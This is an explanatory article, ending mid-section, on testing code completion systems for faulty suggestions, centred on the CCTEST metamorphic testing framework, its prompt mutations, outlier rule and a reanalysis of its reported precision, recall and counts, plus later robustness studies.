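# Testing code completion systems for faulty suggestions and repairing them automatically

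## What is a code completion system, and how can its suggestion be judged faulty?

A code completion system is a tool in a code editor that suggests code to insert at the cursor while a programmer types. Early versions suggested one word at a time, such as the name of a variable. Current systems usually use a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, to suggest whole lines or functions. The editor displays the suggestion in grey until the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. Much of this code is fine, but some of it does not parse, some computes the wrong thing, and some contains a security weakness.

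Testing a completion system means finding faulty suggestions systematically, and repairing means replacing or correcting them automatically. *CCTEST* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presented the first framework to do both for completion systems, and it works from outside, without access to the models. Both tasks need a rule for telling a faulty suggestion from an acceptable one, which software testers call a test oracle. Code completion has several partial oracles, but none that covers every case.

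### From keystroke to suggestion

A code completion system can handle some keystrokes without calling its model. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes how GitHub Copilot, a widely used completion system from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, does this. The extension first checks whether the programmer is typing out the suggestion on the screen, and if so, keeps it there. Otherwise, it looks for a stored suggestion that still fits, then for a request from the previous keystroke that the model is still processing. It builds a new prompt, the text sent to the model, only if all three checks fail.

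The prompt contains the unfinished code and some surrounding material. The cursor is often in the middle of a file, so the code after it matters too. Developers therefore train completion models on a task called fill-in-the-middle. They split a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, put the middle last, and train the model to write it from the other two parts. General chat models handle this task poorly. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, they insert code in the wrong place, repeat the code before the cursor and overwrite the code after it.

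Useful context also lies in other files. Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025), in *Mellum*, describe how the editor maker JetBrains finds it for its own completion model. Their tool splits two pieces of code *x* and *y* into sets of chunks, C(x) and C(y), and computes the overlap:

IoU(x, y) = |C(x) ∩ C(y)| / |C(x) ∪ C(y)|

If two snippets contain eight distinct lines in total and share two of them, their similarity score is 0.25. The completion system adds the highest-scoring snippets from nearby or recently opened files to the prompt. The measure is crude, but it takes almost no time to compute.

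The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a fragment of text a few characters long. The model adds one token to the text and repeats the step until it produces a stop signal or reaches a length limit. A model must also learn where to stop. The untuned Mellum model wrote 16 lines on average, while the tuned versions wrote seven or eight. Finally, the editor adjusts indentation and syntax, determines whether to display one line or several, and shows the programmer a single suggestion.

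### Completions, next edits and agents

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a technical report by Microsoft, gives an example that distinguishes the kinds of help. A programmer wants to rename a function's parameter from `fish` to `food` and has typed `def feed_penguin(penguin, fo`. Single-line completion finishes the word and the line. Whole-function completion would also write the body if the function didn't have one yet. Neither changes existing code, so the old name `fish` remains in the body, where it no longer refers to anything.

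A next edit suggestion deals with that leftover by proposing a change to existing code, inferred from what the programmer has just done. The programmer presses Tab once to apply it. Copilot gained this feature in February 2025, at first only for a window of a few lines around the cursor. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes how the feature was extended to the whole file, using one model to predict where the next edit belongs and another to write it. In the penguin example, the extended feature would reach the distant line that still calls the function with `fish=`.

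The prompts for next edits draw on more than the text near the cursor. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, took apart the source code of two editors and found eight kinds of user action that can set off a request, among them moving the cursor and undoing a change. They also found six sources of context:

- recently viewed code
- the edit history
- the syntax around the cursor
- definitions from other files
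- an outline of the file
- current error messages

Unlike a code completion system, a coding agent takes a task in plain language and carries it out over many steps, reading files, running commands and revising its own work. It can run the tests before it hands anything over, whereas an inline suggestion has to appear while the programmer is still typing, often in code that cannot run yet. In the half-renamed penguin function, for example, the completion `food` is right, but any test run at that moment would fail.

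### Small models and short deadlines

Pavlichenko and colleagues aimed to answer 90% of requests within 500 milliseconds. In production, a request typically took 400 milliseconds, and 700 at peak times. Such a tight time limit rules out the largest models. GitHub found that large general models were accurate but too slow for its next edit feature and that small ones made poor suggestions, so it trained its own model.

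Code completion systems in 2026 therefore usually use fairly small models built for the task. Mellum has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. JetBrains' *next edit suggestions now generally available* (2025) describes a fallback to models bundled with the editor, which run without an internet connection. Pavlichenko and colleagues put these at a fortieth of Mellum's size. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) combines local and cloud models. A local model of 121 million parameters generates suggestions by default, and a large cloud model is used when the programmer's actions indicate that the local suggestion has failed.

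For a long time, Copilot used separate models for completion, nearby edits and distant edits, and a single trigger could require up to four model calls in a row. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes one model trained to do all three tasks. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) replaces token-by-token generation with diffusion, which refines many positions of an edit at once. It reports 39% lower median latency in a production editor at a comparable acceptance rate.

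The deadline for showing a suggestion limits testing as well as generation. A check that takes ten seconds can be used in a laboratory study, but it is too slow to run on each suggestion before the programmer sees it.

### No answer key

A completion prompt usually has no single right output that a tester can compute and compare against, as a sorting program does. The same function can use a loop or recursion, different variable names, or a different library. Often nobody has written down what the function should do, and the programmer may still be deciding. Testers call this the oracle problem. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider it particularly severe for language models.

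A suggestion can also be correct code that the programmer doesn't want. In another of Microsoft's examples, the programmer has typed `Fa`. The older Copilot, which always queried its completion model first, extended this to the class name `FastingPenguin`. The unified model treated the two letters as a typo and proposed `Fish`. Both suggestions are legal code, so which one is right depends only on what the programmer intended.

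Five test oracles are in common use, and they disagree often enough that the choice of one can decide what a study finds.

| Test oracle | Needs | Catches | Misses or misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual comparison with the original code | The finished file | Suggestions that go off course or run on too long | Rejects correct code in another form; rates small slips as nearly perfect |
| Running tests | Code that runs, and tests for it | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Untested cases; insecure or unwanted code that works |
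| Static analysis | An analyser for the language | Undefined names, type errors, known patterns of weakness | Wrong logic in well-formed code |
| Agreement among suggestions for equivalent prompts | Several calls to the system | Suggestions that change with irrelevant details | Errors common to all variants; flags valid alternatives |
| The programmer's acceptance | Real users | Suggestions that people do not want | Errors that users overlook; shifts with timing and length |

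### Comparing texts

The easiest method is to delete the second half of a finished program, have the system complete the first half, and compare its suggestion with the deleted code. Under exact match, a suggestion is correct only if the two texts are identical. Edit similarity gives partial credit, based on the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A common version divides this count by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from one. If the original line is `return a + b` and the system suggests `return a - b`, one character in 12 differs and the similarity is about 92%.

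BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures what share of the suggestion's short runs of tokens also occur in the original. It combines the shares for runs of different lengths by a geometric mean and penalises suggestions that are too short. The usual version goes up to runs of four tokens, but a version that stops at two is easier to follow. If the original is `return a + b`, the faulty suggestion `return a - b` matches three of four single tokens and one of three pairs, which gives √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.5. The suggestion `return b + a` is correct for numbers, but it scores zero because none of its pairs match, even though all four tokens do. Edit similarity also scores the correct line lower than the faulty one, at 83%.

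Li and colleagues give an example from LeetCode, a programming exercise site. Exercise 285 asks for the node with the next larger value after a given node in a binary search tree, a structure that keeps smaller values to the left of each node and larger ones to the right. The reference solution defines a helper function that walks through the tree in order. Copilot, given the same opening lines, produced a solution built on recursive calls. Li and colleagues judged it functionally valid, although its text looks quite different from the reference solution. A textual oracle would have reported a fault, so they call this kind of comparison too strict.

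They nevertheless use BLEU and edit similarity to the original code to measure how much their repairs improve suggestions. Averaging over thousands of suggestions makes this easier to defend, since the average can tolerate noise that would make a judgment of a single suggestion unreliable. But a repair still scores higher for resembling the original, whether or not the code works.

Some text measures agree with human judgment better than exact match does. JetBrains had people rate suggestions for usefulness and compared the ratings with several scores using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For multi-line suggestions, exact match reached only 0.28, a language model acting as judge reached 0.5, and JetBrains' own score reached 0.61. That score is computed by checking from the top whether each suggested line closely resembles some line of the original,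 and stopping at the first that does not.

### Running and analysing the code

Tests check whether a completed function returns the right values, regardless of how its code is written. The standard measure is the pass rate. Its strictest form, pass@1, is the share of tasks on which a single attempt passes all the tests. HumanEval, a common benchmark, has 164 small Python problems, so a model that solved 123 of them on the first attempt would score 75%.

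Tests can miss faulty code. Pavlichenko and colleagues point to extended versions of HumanEval that researchers built because wrong programs were passing the original tests. Most code in an editor also has no tests for the line in question. And a good pass rate does not guarantee good suggestions. In JetBrains' comparison, the open model Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B passed 64% of the tasks in a fill-in-the-middle version of HumanEval, against 54% for the best multilingual Mellum. On JetBrains' own benchmark, which compares the suggested text with the original, Qwen matched exactly in 3% of cases and Mellum in 43%. Pavlichenko and colleagues suspect that larger models tend to write past the end of the block. JetBrains designed that benchmark around the behaviour it had trained Mellum for, and the two sets of tasks differ, so the difference in scoring method explains only part of the reversal.

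Static analysis looks for errors without running the code, so it suits unfinished programs. GitHub gives the example of a model writing `dataet` for `dataset`, which scores 86% on edit similarity but which an analyser would flag as an undefined name. Analysers can also look for the security weaknesses listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. But `return a - b` passes all these checks even if the programmer wanted a sum, because the line doesn't show what was intended.

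### Comparing suggestions with each other

Metamorphic testing can find faults without known correct outputs by checking a relation between outputs. Zheng and colleagues illustrate it with a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should receive the same label, so if the labels differ, at least one is wrong. In general, for a system *f* and inputs x₁ to xₙ, the tester states a relation R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) that must hold if *f* is correct, then looks for inputs that break it.

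CCTEST applies this idea to code completion. It makes small changes to a prompt, such as renaming the parameter `b` to `Param1`, which should produce similar suggestions. If a suggestion is unusually different from the others, CCTEST flags it as an outlier that is probably faulty.

The relation is weaker here than in the textbook case, though. A correct sentiment classifier must give both sentences the same label, but a correct completion system may answer one prompt with a loop and its variant with recursion. So disagreement suggests a fault but doesn't prove one. Zheng and colleagues also note that a language model can produce different outputs for identical prompts, even at settings meant to prevent this. A careful tester therefore also sends the unchanged prompt several times to see how much of the variation the renaming caused. Agreement is weak evidence that the suggestions are correct,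 because no outlier appears if every variant produces the same wrong formula, a limit that Li and colleagues concede.

Li and colleagues considered judging suggestions by running tests, but argued that strict functional correctness is the wrong standard because completion systems assist programmers rather than replace them. A suggestion with the right structure and a sloppy arithmetic error still saves work, since the user can easily fix the error.

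That holds only if the user notices the error, and a plausible slip is hard to notice. Lyu and colleagues surveyed 385 people about next edit suggestions, 241 of them professional developers. Only 12.3% said they explicitly checked the security of the suggested code, and 32.0% said they skimmed suggestions or rarely examined them. These are self-reports about security, so they are only indirect evidence about arithmetic slips. But *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) also cites earlier work in which developers often accepted a snippet and put off checking it. CCTEST also compares suggestions by edit similarity, which barely changes when a minus sign replaces a plus, so the method is weakest at detecting the errors that users are supposed to catch themselves.

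### Asking the programmer

Acceptance is the only one of the five oracles that reflects what the programmer wanted. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number displayed, but it depends on more than quality. GitHub found that tuning for it favours short, simple suggestions. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), the rate rose from 4.89% to 15.43% between two phases of a deployment, after the tool began waiting briefly before displaying suggestions. A user may also accept a suggestion without reading it, and the argument about mending slips has the same weakness.

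### Measuring the oracle

An oracle also makes mistakes, and precision and recall measure them. Precision is the share of flagged suggestions that are faulty. Recall is the share of all faulty suggestions that the oracle flags. Two of CCTEST's authors read 800 suggestions it had flagged at its recommended setting and confirmed that 689 were faulty, a precision of 86%. They also found 104 faulty suggestions that CCTEST had not flagged, which gives a recall of 689 / (689 + 104), or 87%.

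The recall figure needs correcting. The calculation uses a sample of 4,000 unflagged suggestions from five settings, presumably 800 from each, so it gives flagged and unflagged suggestions equal weight. In the full run, CCTEST flagged 33,540 of 182,464 suggestions, leaving more than four unflagged suggestions for every flagged one. If 13% of the unflagged suggestions were faulty, as in the sample, CCTEST missed about 19,000 faults and correctly found about 29,000, which puts its recall nearer 60%.

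## How can rewriting the prompt expose faulty suggestions?

To find outliers, CCTEST sends a half-written function to the completion system once unchanged and up to nine more times, each with a small change. Testers call the original prompt the seed and the changed copies mutants.

Li and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Software Engineering in May 2023. CCTEST also uses the same group of suggestions for repair, removing the outliers and picking a replacement from the rest.

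### Nine small changes to the code

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a parameter, fixed pattern | `def add(a, b):` | `def add(a, Param1):` |
| Rename a parameter, using context | `def add(a, b):` | `def add(a, Add_Param_b):` |
| Rename a local variable, fixed pattern | `res = a > b` | `LocalVar1 = a > b` |
| Rename a local variable, using context | `res = a > b` | `compare_res = a > b` |
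| Replace an arithmetic operator | `a += b` | `a = a + b` |
| Extend a Boolean condition | `if ignore:` | `if ignore == (b==b):` |
| Insert dead code, fixed pattern | no line | `if False: TempVar = a` |
| Insert dead code, using context | no line | `if a != a: add_TempVar = a` |
| Insert a print statement | no line | `print(b)` |

The context versions build the new name from the function's name, here `add` or `compare`. Dead code never runs, because its condition is always false. The two dead-code lines are illustrations, and the other examples come from Li and colleagues.

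The study calls its nine changes structure-consistent, meaning that the program's structure stays the same or nearly so, but three of them can change the program's behaviour. Adding a print statement produces an extra line of output. In Python, `a += b` changes a list in place, which affects any other code that uses the list, while `a = a + b` builds a new list. And `if ignore:` accepts any non-zero number, but the extended condition compares `ignore` with `True`, so it is false when `ignore` is 5. The operator and Boolean changes account for only 758 of the study's 19,898 mutants, so they can't have affected the totals much.

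Renaming a parameter doesn't change what the code does, but it can remove a clue to the parameter's meaning. A reader can guess from `str2` that a parameter holds a second string, but not from `param_temp`. A completion system that gives a different answer after the renaming may be doing what a careful human would do. Li and colleagues accept that names such as `LocalVar1` are rare in real code, but they ranked realism below keeping the changes light, because heavier changes would undermine the assumption that the suggestions should agree.

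All the mutants parsed as valid Python. Li and colleagues also measured how much each change altered the code's structure, using the tree a parser builds, whose nodes represent statements, operators and names. If *m* of a seed's *n* nodes have a match in the mutant's tree, the distance between the two is 1 − m/n, so a seed with 40 nodes and 38 matches has a distance of 0.05. About 90% of the mutants were within 0.05 of their seed and 98% within 0.1. Most of the exceptions were short prompts, where one change affects a larger share of the nodes.

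Researchers also tried rewording the comments in the prompt. Tests of translation software do this by, for instance, swapping one adjective for another, but most code comments have no adjectives to swap.

### Picking out the odd suggestion

CCTEST compares every suggestion in a group with every other by edit similarity. Ten suggestions give 45 pairs. It takes the median of all these scores, the value with half of them on either side, and then counts for each suggestion how many of its own scores fall below that median. If the count reaches a threshold *T*, the suggestion is an outlier:

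oᵢ is an outlier if the number of other suggestions oⱼ with Sim(oᵢ, oⱼ) < median is at least T

An invented group of five suggestions, A to E, shows the rule at work.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Scores below the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | .90 | .80 | .60 | .30 | 2 |
| B | .90 | – | .85 | .65 | .25 | 1 |
| C | .80 | .85 | – | .70 | .35 | 1 |
| D | .60 | .65 | .70 | – | .40 | 2 |
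| E | .30 | .25 | .35 | .40 | – | 4 |

In order, the ten scores are .25, .30, .35, .40, .60, .65, .70, .80, .85 and .90, so the median is .625, halfway between .60 and .65. E scores below the median with all four of the others. With T = 4, CCTEST flags only E, which is plainly the odd one out. With T = 2, it also flags D and A, although A belongs to the closest pair in the group. It flags A but not B because A's score with D is .60, just below the median, while B's is .65, just above it. With T = 1, it flags all five.

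The last result follows from using a median. Unless scores are tied, half the pairs in any group fall below it, whether the suggestions are all excellent or all useless. A low threshold therefore flags nearly every suggestion, and only a high one isolates a suggestion that is very different from all the others. A group of identical suggestions is not flagged, because every score equals the median.

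The published description leaves two details of the rule unclear. Li and colleagues' algorithm uses "at least T", but their explanation says low similarity "for more than T times". Under the second version, T = 4 would flag nothing in the example, and T = 9 could never flag anything, since no suggestion has more than nine others to be compared with. The algorithm also compares each suggestion with itself, which always scores 1. If the median includes these five scores as well as the ten pair scores, it rises to .80, and CCTEST flags D as well as E at T = 4.

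Measuring similarity character by character has its own drawbacks. Li and colleagues considered comparing syntax trees instead, but found this much slower and often imprecise for suggestions of ten lines or fewer. They also report that suggestions with very different text usually differed in structure.

Renaming, though, can make correct suggestions look different. For example, if the correct continuation of the seed is `return a + b`, renaming `b` to `Param1` changes it to `return a + Param1`. The edit similarity between these two correct lines is only 65%, while the faulty `return a - b` is 92% similar to the original line. Li and colleagues don't describe restoring the old names before the comparison, so a system can lose similarity by following a renaming correctly.

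### Twenty-two thousand prompts for each of eight systems

Li and colleagues used 2,910 Python functions as seeds, 613 from a GitHub repository of LeetCode solutions and 2,297 from CodeSearchNet, a research collection of open-source functions. They cut each function in half, used the first half as the prompt and kept the second half for measuring repairs. Whole functions averaged 149 tokens in the LeetCode set and 115 in CodeSearchNet, so a typical prompt was a few lines long.

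Some changes don't apply to every function. For example, a change that replaces `+=` only works on functions that contain it. The seeds therefore produced 19,898 mutants, rather than the 26,190 expected from nine per seed. Together, the seeds and mutants make 22,808 prompts, or 182,464 test inputs when each prompt is sent to eight systems.

Copilot was the only commercial system of the eight. The others were open models with between 110 million and 6 billion parameters:

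- two sizes of CodeParrot, trained on Python
- two sizes of GPT-Neo, and the related GPT-J
- two sizes of CodeGen, from the software company Salesforce

All the tested systems date from 2022 or earlier, so the results describe that generation. For the open models, Li and colleagues switched off sampling, the random choice among likely next tokens, so that the same prompt should always give the same suggestion. For Copilot, they used its top-ranked suggestion. If Copilot's answers to an unchanged prompt varied between requests, they would have attributed that variation to the mutations.

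Another approach is to send one prompt to several systems and compare their answers. This works badly for code completion, because Copilot tended to write a long block where other systems wrote a line or two. That difference reflects how much code each system usually writes, and is little help in telling which suggestion is correct.

Running the completions for one seed and its mutants took about 82 seconds of GPU time on average, so all 2,910 seeds would take about 66 GPU-hours per system. On a service that charges per request, each test is billed for up to ten requests.

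### What the test flagged

Only 58 of the 182,464 prompts got no suggestion, and 41 of those were prompts to Copilot. Li and colleagues suspect that Copilot withholds a suggestion when its model fails to produce valid or high-confidence code.

The number of outliers depends heavily on the threshold.

| T | Suggestions flagged | Share of all suggestions | Share of Copilot's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
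| 1 | 169,691 | 93.0% | 66.2% |
| 3 | 145,655 | 79.8% | 40.7% |
| 5 | 116,858 | 64.0% | 27.9% |
| 7 | 78,802 | 43.2% | 19.5% |
| 9 | 33,540 | 18.4% | 10.9% |

Li and colleagues recommend T = 9, the setting that produces the 33,540 flagged inputs reported in the study's abstract. That count exceeds the "around 18K test inputs" they came from because the study counts a prompt once for every system whose suggestion CCTEST flagged. The 18K figure appears to be the 17,899 CodeSearchNet prompts, without the LeetCode ones.

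Copilot had the fewest outliers at every threshold. At T = 9, the open models' outlier rates ranged from 16.5% for GPT-J to 22.1% for the small version of CodeParrot. Larger models had slightly fewer outliers than smaller ones of the same family. The larger CodeParrot has about 14 times as many parameters as the small version, but its outlier rate was only 1.6 percentage points lower, at 20.5%.

These rates compare consistency rather than quality, because each suggestion is judged against the median of its own group. Copilot's low rate at T = 1 suggests that it often returned identical or nearly identical suggestions, since few other patterns would produce such a low rate.

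Memorisation may explain part of Copilot's lead. Copilot had an outlier rate of 6.0% on the LeetCode prompts and 12.2% on CodeSearchNet. The LeetCode solutions came from a public GitHub repository, and Li and colleagues note that Copilot's training data reportedly included most of GitHub's open-source code. A model that has memorised a popular solution can reproduce it even when a few names are changed. But the open models also had fewer outliers on LeetCode than on CodeSearchNet, so the exercises may simply be more predictable than ordinary code.

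### Which changes exposed the most

The two kinds of dead code together produced about a third of the outliers that came from mutants, 34.6% on LeetCode and 33.5% on CodeSearchNet. Renaming local variables produced 28.9% and 26.8%. The operator and Boolean changes produced very few, and Li and colleagues attribute this to how few functions those changes fit.

Their counts of mutants allow a fairer comparison, because if every change were equally potent, each would have the same share of the outliers as of the mutants. Renaming a local variable to a fixed pattern such as `LocalVar1` supplied 11.8% of the LeetCode mutants but 17.0% of the outliers. Dead code written with context also exceeded its share on both sets. The operator change supplied 5.9% of the LeetCode mutants and 3.5% of the outliers, so it produced few outliers even for how rarely it was applied. The Boolean change fell short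 of its share on both sets, although Li and colleagues call it effective at disturbing the systems.

At T = 9, 3,008 outliers, about 9% of the total, came from unchanged prompts. Li and colleagues offer these as evidence that ordinary code also triggers bad suggestions. The eight systems received 23,280 unchanged prompts and 159,184 mutants, so CCTEST flagged 12.9% of the suggestions for unchanged prompts and 19.2% of those for mutants. If the changes made no difference, the two rates should be about equal. The mutations evidently cause some of the outliers, whether by confusing the model or merely by putting a longer name into the text. The 12.9% rate is therefore more relevant to what users ordinarily experience.

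In LeetCode exercise 1153, the function `canConvert(str1, str2)` must decide whether replacing letters throughout one string can turn it into another. The reference solution loops over the characters and records which letter maps to which. Given the original prompt, GPT-J instead wrote a separate line for each letter, starting with `mapping["a"]` and `mapping["b"]`. Renaming the parameter `str2` to `param_temp` led it to write something much closer to the reference. Li and colleagues infer that the first answer was a fault in the system rather than a limit of the model's ability, since the same model could do better after a trivial change. The inference is reasonable, and a programmer using the original names would have received the bad suggestion. But resembling the reference doesn't prove that the second version works.

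Copilot did worse on the rewritten prompt for exercise 38, `countAndSay(n)`, which must return a term in a sequence where each term describes the digits of the one before (1, 11, 21, 1211). On the original prompt, Copilot nearly reproduced the reference solution. When CCTEST gave a local variable a numbered name, Copilot continued the numbering with line after line like `localvar4 = 0`, `localvar5 = 0`, `localvar6 = 0`. The suggestion is useless, and CCTEST was right to flag it. But a numbered name makes more numbered names likely, and few programmers would have typed one, so the case is better evidence of how a language model follows surface patterns than of what Copilot's users were likely to see.

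### How many flagged suggestions were faulty?

Two authors checked 800 flagged suggestions by hand at each of the five thresholds, 100 from each system. Precision rose from 27% at T = 1 to 86% at T = 9, as expected if suggestions that differ more from the rest are more often bad.

Of the 800 suggestions flagged at T = 9, 111 were false alarms. Li and colleagues trace 59% of these to groups in which the suggestions were almost all identical. Suppose nine suggestions match exactly and the tenth has one extra space. Then 36 of the 45 pairs score 1, so the median is 1, and all nine pairs that include the tenth suggestion score below it. CCTEST therefore flags the tenth suggestion at the strictest setting, even though the extra space is trivial. A seemingly simple remedy is to flag a suggestion only if it also differs from the others by some minimum distance. Removing all 66 of these false alarms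 without losing a true one would raise precision to about 94%.

Another 26% came from vague prompts, where the suggestions all differed from one another. Because there was no majority to compare them with, the two readers did not regard any suggestion as an outlier. The readers were therefore judging partly whether a suggestion stood out from its group, not just whether the code worked. A wrong suggestion in such a varied group could count as a false alarm, so the 86% measures both how well the rule matches the two readers' judgment of what counts as an outlier and how often it finds bad code.

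Weighting flagged and unflagged suggestions by their true numbers brings recall at T = 9 down from 87% to about 60%, and the same correction works for the other thresholds. Let F be the number flagged and U the number not flagged, and let *p* and *q* be the shares of each that the readers found faulty:

recall = pF / (pF + qU)

The results below again assume that the readers checked 800 unflagged suggestions at each threshold.

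| T | Precision | Recall as reported | Recall after weighting | Total faulty suggestions implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 89% | 99% | 46,000 |
| 3 | 43% | 90% | 97% | 64,000 |
| 5 | 54% | 86% | 92% | 68,000 |
| 7 | 67% | 86% | 82% | 65,000 |
| 9 | 86% | 87% | 60% | 48,000 |

With weighting, recall falls as the threshold gets stricter. This is expected, because a stricter threshold flags fewer suggestions and so has to miss more faults, yet the reported recall hardly changes.

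The weighting also weakens the case for T = 9. Li and colleagues chose it partly for its F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are. In their figures, T = 9 scores 0.87 and T = 7 scores 0.75. After weighting, T = 7 is slightly ahead, at 0.74 against 0.71. T = 9 is still the better choice for keeping false alarms low, but someone who wants to find as many faults as possible would choose a lower value.

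The estimates in the last column run from 46,000 to 68,000, but the true number of faulty suggestions can't change, because the suggestions are the same at every threshold. Samples of this size should put each estimate within about 5,000 of the true number. Most likely, the readers' standard shifted with the suggestions they were reading, because a mediocre suggestion looks worse next to some suggestions than next to others. The 60% is therefore a rough figure too. If the highest total is right, CCTEST at T = 9 caught only 42% of the faults.

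### The printed rule cannot produce the reported counts

At T = 9, a suggestion is an outlier only if it scores below the median against nine others. This requires a group of ten suggestions, which in turn requires a seed to which all nine changes apply. The Boolean change applied to only 38 of the 613 LeetCode seeds, so at most 38 LeetCode groups have ten suggestions. Any one system could therefore have at most 380 outliers on LeetCode, but Li and colleagues report 904 for CodeParrot.

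Like CodeParrot, other systems have reported outlier counts above the possible maximum. On CodeSearchNet, the operator change has the fewest seeds, 153, which allows at most 1,530 outliers per system, but all eight systems have at least 2,184. Of the 16 counts reported at T = 9, only Copilot's 293 on LeetCode is within its limit.

The lower thresholds have the same problem. A seed had 7.8 suggestions on average, so a typical suggestion had about seven others to compare with. Half of all comparisons score below the median, so the average suggestion should have about 3.5 low scores, or at most 4.5 if the median includes comparisons of suggestions with themselves. But 93% of suggestions reportedly had at least one low score, 80% at least three, 64% at least five, 43% at least seven and 18% at least nine. These shares require an average of at least 0.93 + 2 × (0.80 + 0.64 + 0.43 + 0.18), or about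 5.0.

Li and colleagues must therefore have applied a different rule from the one they printed. The reported total falls by more than half between T = 7 and T = 9. This counts against the possibility that T = 9 meant "all the others", however many a seed had, because the two settings would then give the same result for every group of eight or fewer. A cut-off above the median would raise the counts at the lower thresholds, and larger groups of suggestions would raise them at T = 9 as well. The public documentation of CCTEST's code describes how to run the mutations and add new ones, but it doesn't make clear how the threshold worked.

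This problem doesn't affect the precision figures, because the two readers judged suggestions that CCTEST had actually flagged, whatever rule it used. But it makes the study harder to repeat from its description. With T = 9, the printed rule can flag at most 15,280 suggestions across the eight systems, less than half the reported number, and most seeds can't produce an outlier. A tester building a similar tool would do better to set the threshold as a share of the suggestions in each group.

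## Do other studies find the same sensitivity, and are newer models and coding agents steadier?

CCTEST flags a suggestion for being different, but a different suggestion can still be correct. Later studies have measured both how often a harmless change to the prompt alters the suggestion and how often it makes a correct suggestion incorrect. When researchers rewrite code without changing its behaviour, the success rates of coding agents from 2025 and 2026 fall by 0 to about 14 percentage points. The largest drops are on a benchmark that was probably in the models' training data.

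The pass rate can hide much of the sensitivity. Suppose a system solves 70 of 100 tasks, and renaming some variables makes it fail ten of those and solve eight others. The result changes on 18 tasks, but the pass rate only drops from 70% to 68%.

### Early results on Copilot and other models

In an experiment published in 2023, researchers asked Copilot to write 892 Java methods from their documentation comments. They then reworded the comments, some by hand and some automatically, keeping the meaning the same. Copilot recommended different code in about 46% of cases, and the rewording might have affected correctness in about 28%. A new wording can also turn a wrong method into a right one, so the pass rate didn't necessarily fall by 28 points.

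*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that changes comments, names and syntax, counts only the losses. It uses a worst-case pass rate, under which a system gets credit for a task only if it passes the tests on every variant of the prompt:

worst-case pass rate = (tasks solved on all *s* variants) / (all tasks)

In the example with 100 tasks, the worst-case rate over the original and the renamed version is 60%. This measure is useful because a programmer can't tell in advance which wording will cause a failure. But it also penalises randomness. A system that solves a task 90% of the time, whatever the variables are called, has a 0.9⁵ = 59% chance of solving all five of five variants. A fair comparison would therefore also send the unchanged prompt five times.

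In *Understanding the robustness of transformer-based code intelligence via code transformation*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) implemented 27 behaviour-preserving changes for Java and 24 for Python. They measured how these changes affected code completion, summarisation and search by Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Models that worked from the code's syntax tree were steadier under most changes than models that read the code only as a sequence of tokens. Inserting or deleting code and changing names had the greatest impact. Similarly, dead code and renamed local variables produced most of the outliers in CCTEST.

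### Comparing what the programs return

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, compare programs by running them, so differences in their text don't matter. Their method starts from a description of a function and has four steps:

1. A language model rewords the description several times. The function's name, its parameters and any worked examples stay the same.
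2. The model writes a target program from the original description and another program from each rewording.
3. A fuzzer, a tool that generates varied inputs automatically, produces 20 inputs for the target program.
4. Every program runs on these inputs. If more than half of the other programs disagree with the target on at least one input, the method flags the target as faulty.

Wang and Zhu tried this on the 164 HumanEval problems with GPT-4, which got 24 of them wrong. With five rewordings, the method flagged 30 programs, of which 18 were faulty.

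| Version of the method | Faulty programs found | Flagged programs that were faulty | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rewordings | 58.3% | 60.9% | 6.5% |
| Five rewordings | 75.0% | 60.0% | 8.6% |
| Seven rewordings | 75.0% | 52.9% | 11.4% |
| Original description sent five times | 58.3% | 56.5% | 7.1% |
| Five rewordings, flagging any disagreement | 83.3% | 36.7% | 22.1% |

Sending GPT-4 the same description five times found about 14 of the 24 faulty programs, and rewording it found four more. Most of the method's detections therefore came from GPT-4's randomness, and the evidence that rewording helps comes from very few programs.

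In Wang and Zhu's study, rejecting the flagged programs would raise GPT-4's accuracy from 85.4% to 95.5%, because 128 of the 134 remaining programs were correct. It would also reject 12 correct programs. Wang and Zhu state that accuracy would rise to 89.0%, but that figure is the share of all programs that the method judged correctly, either by flagging incorrect ones or by letting correct ones through.

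Running the code avoids false alarms over an extra space, a new variable name or a loop in place of recursion. It can also catch a wrong minus sign, which barely changes edit similarity.

But an unfinished snippet often can't run. It may stop halfway through a function, use a variable that isn't defined yet or depend on a database. It may also write to a file instead of returning a value, which leaves no simple output to compare. The method also needs a description to reword and a fixed set of parameters, so that all the programs accept the same inputs. HumanEval problems include both, but a programmer's unfinished code may not.

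Wang and Zhu found that the method missed faults mainly when the rewordings were so alike that GPT-4 made the same mistake each time. It raised false alarms mainly when the rewordings resembled each other more than they resembled the original. In one problem, the function must remove every number that occurs more than once, so `[1, 2, 2, 3]` becomes `[1, 3]`. The rewordings asked it to eliminate duplicates, which most programmers would take to mean `[1, 2, 3]`. Wang and Zhu describe this as a clustering effect, but the rewordings also changed the task.

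### A newer model that seemed to lose its understanding

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a benchmark in which the model must predict the exact output of a small Python function for a given input. Predicting output is a different task from completing code, but a model that can follow a function should be able to do so whatever its variables are called.

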